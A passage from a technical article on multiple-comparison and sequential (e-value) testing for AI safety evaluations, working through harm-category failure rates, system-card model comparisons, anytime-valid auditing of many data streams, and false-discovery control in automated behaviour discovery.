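Closed testing nevertheless found an effect in all six subgroups. The other five results were all above 2.31, so the test rejected every set that included any of them. The three remaining sets were women, people with higher incomes, and the two subgroups together. For the two together, the larger result was 2.12, which exceeded the threshold of 1.92. For each subgroup alone, the threshold was 1.65, and both results exceeded it.

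Case A has the opposite result because most of its categories are clean. In the exercise study, the strong subgroups were enough to reject nearly all the sets, so the result for women had to pass only two lenient tests. In case A, each elevated category has to pass when tested together with eight clean categories, which add no evidence but still increase the correction.

Lee and colleagues also point out that overlapping subgroups can be logically linked. If inactivity affects some smokers, it must affect some women or some men, because every smoker is one or the other. Researchers can use such links to name additional groups. Harm categories usually have no such links, since a model can exceed the limit for fraud whatever its unsafe rate for self-harm.

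### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5

OpenAI reports results by category when it compares a new model with the previous one. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 using the deployment simulation method of Williams and colleagues, in which a model writes new replies in past conversations. OpenAI ran a two-sided Fisher's exact test at level 0.1 for each category of disallowed content, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

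Two changes were significant. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that sexual content was still rare enough to meet its safety bar and that the model's overall risk had not materially changed.

The expected number of false alarms depends on the number of categories. OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-5.4 compared nine categories of disallowed content. If the GPT-5.6 comparison also covered nine and none had truly changed, there would be up to 0.9 false alarms on average. If the categories were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be up to 61%, and the probability of two or more would be up to 23%. Two significant results out of nine are therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

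The Simes p-value can't be calculated from the published percentages alone because it also depends on the sample sizes. Only two of the nine categories had p-values of 0.1 or less, so the Simes test at level 0.1 rejects only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.1/9 (about 0.011) or both are at most 0.2/9 (about 0.022). The table shows what would happen at three sample sizes, assuming rates of 0.05% and 0.07% for sexual content and 0.03% and 0.018% for mental health.

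| Replies from each model | p-value for sexual content | p-value for mental health | Simes test of nine categories at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.030 | 0.044 | does not reject |
| 200,000 | 0.012 | 0.018 | rejects (0.083) |
| 300,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | rejects (0.015) |

Samples of these sizes are realistic. A fall of this size in mental health responses would need roughly 100,000 or more replies from each model to be significant at the 0.1 level, and Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

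The result for 200,000 replies also shows a problem with two-sided global tests. The rise in sexual content isn't enough for a rejection by itself, since 9 × 0.0117 is 0.105. The test rejects only because the fall in mental health responses also has a small p-value. A developer that used this test as a release rule would hold back the model partly because it had improved. A large enough fall in mental health responses would cause a rejection even if no other category changed.

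The two-sided test is valid, but its null hypothesis is that nothing changed. For a release decision, the relevant null hypothesis is that nothing got worse, which the evaluator can test with one-sided p-values. For sexual content, the one-sided p-value at 200,000 replies is about 0.0058, and multiplying by nine gives 0.053. If the evaluator split the allowed 10% error rate equally between a test for "worse" and a test for "better", at 5% each, neither would reject.

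OpenAI's lenient threshold makes sense for finding categories that deserve a closer look, but it is less suitable for concluding that the other categories did not change, because rare harms can rise a lot without producing a significant result. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. If GPT-5.5's rate were half that, 100,000 replies from each model would typically contain about 9 and 4 violations. Those counts give a p-value of 0.27, so a doubling of harassment would usually go unflagged, even without a correction.

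The same difficulty affects OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which describes a regression on hate in its image tests as not statistically significant. A confidence interval for the change would show how large a regression is still consistent with the data.

OpenAI used a different test, the exact paired McNemar test, in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, and found significant changes from the previous production model only in gore and sexual content. If both simulations in the GPT-5.6 comparison used the same conversations, McNemar's test would have been the better choice there too.

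### The case for reporting each category

To fix the model, a developer needs to know which categories got worse. A rise in sexual content and a rise in disallowed mental health responses call for different training data, different experts and perhaps different safeguards in the meantime. In case A, the Simes verdict would justify holding the release, but the developer would still have twelve categories to investigate.

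Categories also differ in how much harm an unsafe response can do. The Simes p-value in case A is 0.040 whether the four elevated categories include weapons and child sexual exploitation or only defamation and intellectual property. Weighting the categories or setting separate limits for them can help, but readers may disagree with the evaluator's choices. Readers who see the category results can apply their own judgement, and they will often have to, because Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

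Correcting for multiple tests also increases the chance of missing a real excess. With 500 prompts, an uncorrected test detects a category at twice the limit in 54% of evaluations, compared with 21% at the Bonferroni threshold. The uncorrected test produces at most 0.37 false alarms per evaluation on average. If a false alarm leads to a few days of extra testing and a missed excess exposes the public to a dangerous model, the uncorrected test is the better choice for deciding what to investigate.

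### The case for a single verdict

A release decision is yes or no, so a list of category results isn't enough without a rule for how many bad ones are too many. If there is no rule, a developer can see the results and call two elevated categories acceptable, while a critic objects to even one. A global test sets the rule in advance. With twelve independent categories at the limit, the Simes test wrongly holds up the release in 2.3% of evaluations, compared with 32% if any significant uncorrected test can stop it. A developer is more likely to accept a binding rule with a known, low false alarm rate, and will find it harder to dispute the result.

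A single verdict also prevents the developer from explaining away the evidence one category at a time. In case A, a report that uses Holm's method would name no category. Chance is a reasonable explanation for any one of the four high counts, but a poor explanation for all four together.

This advantage is smaller than case A suggests. In the earlier example with four categories at 2% and eight at zero, the Simes test detects a problem in 63% of evaluations, and Holm names at least one category in 60%. Detecting a problem is much easier than identifying a particular category, since Holm names any given one of the four in only about 21% of evaluations.

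### Choosing a report for the decision

An evaluator can report one verdict and also name categories. The Simes test of all twelve categories is one of the tests in closed testing, so a single 5% error budget covers the global verdict, the lower bounds and any named categories. For case A, a good report would state that the model exceeds the limit in at least one category, that at least two of the four elevated categories are over it, and that the data can't show which ones. It would also list every category's count and p-value, and mark the four elevated categories as candidates for a new round of testing.

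Some decisions need only one part of such a report, and others need a different test.

| Decision | Procedure | Result in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to hold a release because some category is over the limit | one-sided Simes test | hold |
| Whether to state publicly that a particular category is over the limit | Holm, or Hommel if the Simes guarantee holds | no category named |
| Whether the problem extends beyond one category | test of "at least *k*", or closed testing | at least two categories |
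| Which categories to test again with new prompts | uncorrected tests, or Benjamini-Hochberg for a long list | the four elevated ones |
| Whether an update made any category worse | Simes test on one-sided comparisons with the earlier model | requires the earlier model's results |
| Whether to certify that every category is below the limit | intersection-union test | not certified |

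## Testing repeatedly while evidence accumulates

The tests described so far suit an evaluator who fixes the categories and the number of prompts in advance and calculates the p-values once. Many evaluators instead check early results, add prompts where failures appear, and add a category when a tester finds a new kind of harm. Each of these practices creates another opportunity for a small p-value to occur by chance. E-values, a different measure of evidence, allow all three practices but require more data to reach the same conclusion.

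### How repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

Suppose an evaluator recalculates the binomial p-value after every response in a category whose true unsafe rate is exactly the 1% limit. If one of the first five responses is unsafe, the p-value is 0.049 or less, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the rate exceeds the limit. This happens in 4.9% of evaluations, so the first five responses alone produce almost all of the 5% false alarm rate the test is meant to allow, with hundreds of tests remaining. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), stopping the first time a p-value falls below a fixed level can produce a false alarm rate of 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

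Repeated testing also produces many false positives in finite samples. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. They checked the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped each trial at the first p-value below 0.05. This gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials.

Extending a test only where failures appear has a smaller effect. Suppose an evaluator collects another 500 responses whenever a category has seven, eight or nine unsafe responses out of 500, and then tests all 1,000 together. For a category at the limit, the false alarm rate rises from 3.1% to 5.5%.

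Adding categories during testing is worse. Suppose an evaluator starts with one category, adds another after each failure to reject, and recalculates the Bonferroni threshold for the current number of categories. If the categories are independent and all at the limit, the chance of a false alarm by the twelfth category is 9.1%, compared with 2.3% if all twelve are on the list from the start.

An evaluator who wants only one or two early looks at the data can plan for them. Patra and Jha describe a clinical trial design that requires a p-value below about 0.005 halfway through or below about 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The guarantee fails if the evaluator doesn't follow the planned schedule of looks.

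### Evidence as a bet

An e-value can be understood as the result of a bet against the category null. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each unsafe response multiplies the stake by 2, and each safe response multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. For a category exactly at the limit, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

If the unsafe rate is below 1%, the larger multiplier comes up less often and the expected multiplier is below 1. So if the category null is true, the stake never grows on average, however many responses the evaluator collects. An e-value is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null, and a large e-value is evidence against the null.

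The evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at level 0.05 once the stake reaches 20. If the evaluator stops betting at that point, the expected final stake is still at most 1, because stopping can't turn a fair or losing game into a winning one. Every run that reaches 20 ends with at least 20, so the probability of reaching it is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds over the whole test, so the evaluator can check the stake after each response, stop early, or pause and resume months later.

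The test can catch a very unsafe category quickly, since five unsafe responses among the first 51 are enough. Each multiplier is the probability of its outcome at an unsafe rate of 2% divided by its probability at 1%, so the bet is designed to detect a rate of about 2%. Smaller excesses over 1% are harder to detect because the stake tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 1.44%. At a rate of 1.2%, for example, the stake will usually never reach 20.

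### Combining the bets

The simplest way to test the global null is to average the categories' e-values. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the categories are independent, so the average is also an e-value.

Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that no rule that treats all categories alike and works under any dependence between them can give a larger value than the average, except where that larger value is 1 or less and so useless as evidence. Suppose a rule combined e-values averaging 5 into a value of 6. If the categories received those e-values in random order with probability 1/5, and all received zero otherwise, each category's expected value would be 1, so its e-value would be valid. But the combined value would have an expectation of at least 6/5, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

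Their proof also rules out any benefit from an e-value version of the Simes test. This version multiplies the *k*-th largest e-value by *k*/*m* for each *k* and takes the largest result. It is valid under any dependence between the e-values, but the result never exceeds their average.

The average can use unequal weights, fixed in advance, for categories of different severity. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also allows part of the weight to go to the constant 1, which amounts to keeping some money out of the bet. An evaluator can use this reserve for categories added later, for example by splitting the starting stake into 20 equal parts, betting 12 on the existing categories and holding back the other 8.

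Multiplying the e-values can produce much stronger evidence, but it requires more assumptions. The product is valid if the categories are independent, or if each e-value is fair given the ones before it. Chi and colleagues show that it is also valid under a form of negative dependence in which high e-values coincide no more often than under independence. Positive dependence can make the product invalid. For example, if all twelve categories always had the same count, their product would reach 20 whenever that count was eight or more out of 500, which happens in 13% of evaluations at the limit.

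The product also shrinks when most categories are clean, because each category with no unsafe responses among 500 multiplies it by 0.006. A compromise for independent categories is to multiply the e-values in every possible group of three and average the results. Vovk and Wang include such averages among the valid rules for combining e-values.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| E-value of each elevated category | 14 | 58 |
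| Average of all twelve | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Product of all twelve | 0.00003 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average over all groups of three | 58 | 0.15 |

The average is well below 20 in both cases. The four elevated categories in case A have a product of about 42,000, but multiplying by the values for the eight clean ones reduces it to almost nothing. The average over groups of three would reject in case A, provided the evaluator had chosen it in advance and the categories were independent. It could not reject in case B, where only one category is elevated.

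### Categories that share a history

When an evaluator monitors several categories over time, results in one category can affect when testing stops in all of them. Each bet must therefore be fair given everything the evaluator knows, including results in other categories. This condition is easy to satisfy if every category has its own randomly drawn prompts, because past responses about weapons don't help predict the next response about fraud. If the bets are fair in this sense, the average across categories is valid at any stopping time, even one triggered by a single category.

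When responses are graded for several categories, a label in one category can help predict the label in another. Suppose a fifth of the responses that are unsafe for fraud are also unsafe for privacy. If the evaluator bets on privacy only after seeing that a response is unsafe for fraud, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.99, or 1.19, so the stake grows on average even if privacy is within its limit. Placing all the bets before reading any labels prevents this.

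*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) shows a subtler version of the problem. Choe and Ramdas tested whether sequences of zeros and ones were random, using bets that were fair given a summary of the data but not given the data themselves. They stopped each test at the first run of five zeros, which can't be identified from the summary. Over 10,000 random sequences, the e-value at that point averaged 1.39, when it should average at most 1.

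Their remedy is an adjuster, a function that shrinks the highest e-value reached so far. One valid adjuster takes half the square root of that value, which would reduce an e-value of 58 to 3.8. Where possible, designing bets that are fair given the full history sacrifices much less evidence.

### The price of stopping at any time

The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value. The averages for cases A and B therefore correspond to p-values of about 0.21 and 0.20, while the fixed-sample Simes p-values are 0.040 and 0.023. To reach an average of 20 at the end of the test, case B would need 16 unsafe responses in its elevated category, compared with 13 for Simes. Case A would need 14 in each of its four elevated categories, compared with 11 for Simes.

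Better stakes would not have changed the result. Even if the evaluator had known the counts and chosen the most profitable multipliers of this kind, the averages would have been only about 5.0 and 7.4.

More prompts can make up the difference. If one category has a true unsafe rate of 2% and the others are clean, the average needs roughly 1,400 or more responses per category to reach 20. A fixed-sample Bonferroni test with 1,000 responses per category detects the same problem slightly more than half the time.

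Patra and Jha found a similar loss of power in their simulated trial when the app had a small real effect. By 200 pupils per group, their e-value tests had detected the effect in 17% to 21% of trials, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that size. But the e-value tests had a false positive rate of only about 2% over 100 looks. The Simes test is better for an evaluation run once on a fixed set of prompts, while e-values make more sense for monitoring a deployed model indefinitely.

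### Auditing many streams at once

Three papers from 2026 apply these methods to AI systems. Two test a global null, and the third names individual behaviours.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) considers an auditor who receives results from many data streams, such as different kinds of medical image. The global null is that the average error is zero in every stream. Each stream has its own betting stake, and the size of the next bet depends on the results so far. The paper compares four tests that all keep the false alarm rate at or below *a*. The Bonferroni test requires the largest stake to reach *k*/*a* for *k* streams. The other three use the average of the stakes, their product, and a "balanced" combination of half the average plus half the product.

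Their main results are upper bounds on how long each test takes to detect a real problem. The table gives the leading terms of these bounds when there are many streams and *a* is very small.

| Test | One faulty stream | All streams faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/*a*) + ln *k* | ln(1/*a*) + ln *k* |
| Average | ln(1/*a*) + ln *k* | ln(1/*a*) |
| Product | ln(1/*a*) + *k* ln *k* | ln(1/*a*)/*k* |
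| Balanced | ln(1/*a*) + ln *k* | ln(1/*a*)/*k* |

The last column makes the product look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out a term in the product's full bound. That term depends on how faulty the streams are and doesn't shrink as the number of streams grows.

Simulations with 250 streams at level 0.01 fit the overall pattern. When 1% of the streams were faulty, the Bonferroni and average tests rejected fastest, while the product test had not rejected after 1,000 steps. At 30%, all four tests took about the same time. At 75%, the product and balanced tests typically rejected within 50 steps, ahead of the other two. The product and balanced tests were also fastest on a medical image model that was biased in eight of ten groups. After the researchers corrected the bias in every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test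 close behind.

The balanced test is attractive because the auditor rarely knows how many streams are faulty. However, like the product, it is vulnerable to positive dependence. It also gives only about 2.4 in case A and 2.5 in case B, half of what the average gives in each case, because the product adds almost nothing.

A safety evaluator would also need to change the bets. Bharti and colleagues test for deviations in either direction, so a category far below its limit would count as evidence against the null. They also cap the size of each bet, so with a 1% limit, an unsafe response could multiply the stake by only about 1.5.

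### Choosing where to test next

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor decides after each result which kind of case to test next. The global null, called the "model's null", is that the system meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of cases. The auditor doesn't have to list the subgroups beforehand. If the null is true, the system is accurate enough in every subgroup the auditor might choose, so a bet on its next answer is fair regardless of the choice.

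The same idea works for harm categories. An evaluator can keep one stake and move it to whichever category looks worst, including one added during testing. Betting on categories without unsafe responses shrinks the stake, and 50 safe responses from each of twelve categories would reduce it to 0.002. To avoid this, the evaluator can explore without betting, then bet only on new responses from the suspicious category.

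Zhou and colleagues also test an "auditor's null", which states that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a set budget of cases and keep sampling failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can have useful power against this null until the auditor has used the whole budget. The auditor can run both of their tests without a correction, as with the tests for "unsafe somewhere" and "safe everywhere".

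In one experiment, researchers added faults to a simulated system that answered science questions. The best adaptive method learned where failures occurred and how often, and allowed for a period of searching before it found them. An auditor who already knew the faulty subgroup could reject the null hypothesis that the system was safe after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often missed the faults and passed the system, so a pass from a weak auditor is poor evidence of safety.

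A second experiment used a language model that extracted 28 categories of information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. When the minimum acceptable accuracy was 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than the fixed plans.

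Samples this small are enough because these failures are common. With a 1% limit and a true unsafe rate of 2%, even an evaluator who bets only on the right category needs at least 770 responses on average. Adaptive sampling also doesn't guarantee efficiency. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) estimated models' average scores on fixed sets of questions and found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

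### Naming behaviours

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) test many separate null hypotheses because they want a list of specific behaviours. One AI model proposes hypotheses about another, for example that it writes longer recipes in French than in English, and tests them by sending it prompts. Without statistical safeguards, this produces many false findings. When the researchers simply asked models about their own behaviour in text tasks, they obtained an average of 7.5 claimed discoveries per run, but only about one held up when tested on 100 new prompts.

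Their safeguard is the e-BH procedure, the e-value counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *m*/(*ka*), and rejects the *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below *a* under any dependence. Adding e-BH to existing discovery methods greatly reduced false findings but also removed 36% of the true ones. At level 0.05, e-BH would identify no category as unsafe in case A or case B. That would require, for example, four categories with e-values of at least 60 each, or one with an e-value of at least 240.

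Part of the loss occurs because e-BH requires an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before testing begins, and a generous limit makes the evidence requirement too strict. The proposed method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the results from influencing that number too much, DISCO shows the AI model that chooses the next hypothesis only a coarse summary of the evidence so far. It also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value passes a set maximum or it has been through a set number of rounds. The final threshold allows for the small chance that a true null passes the maximum.

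With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the average numbers of verified discoveries per run were:

| Tasks | DISCO | Similar method with a preset limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Images | 6.9 | 4.1 |

The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less for both methods. DISCO's guarantee is slightly weaker than e-BH's, since the version in these experiments holds with a probability of about 97% on average. Neither method can fix a badly posed hypothesis. In a task about whether image models draw too many right-handed people, self-reports filtered through e-BH still had an estimated false discovery rate of 29%. The researchers suspect this was partly because some hypotheses couldn't be properly tested.
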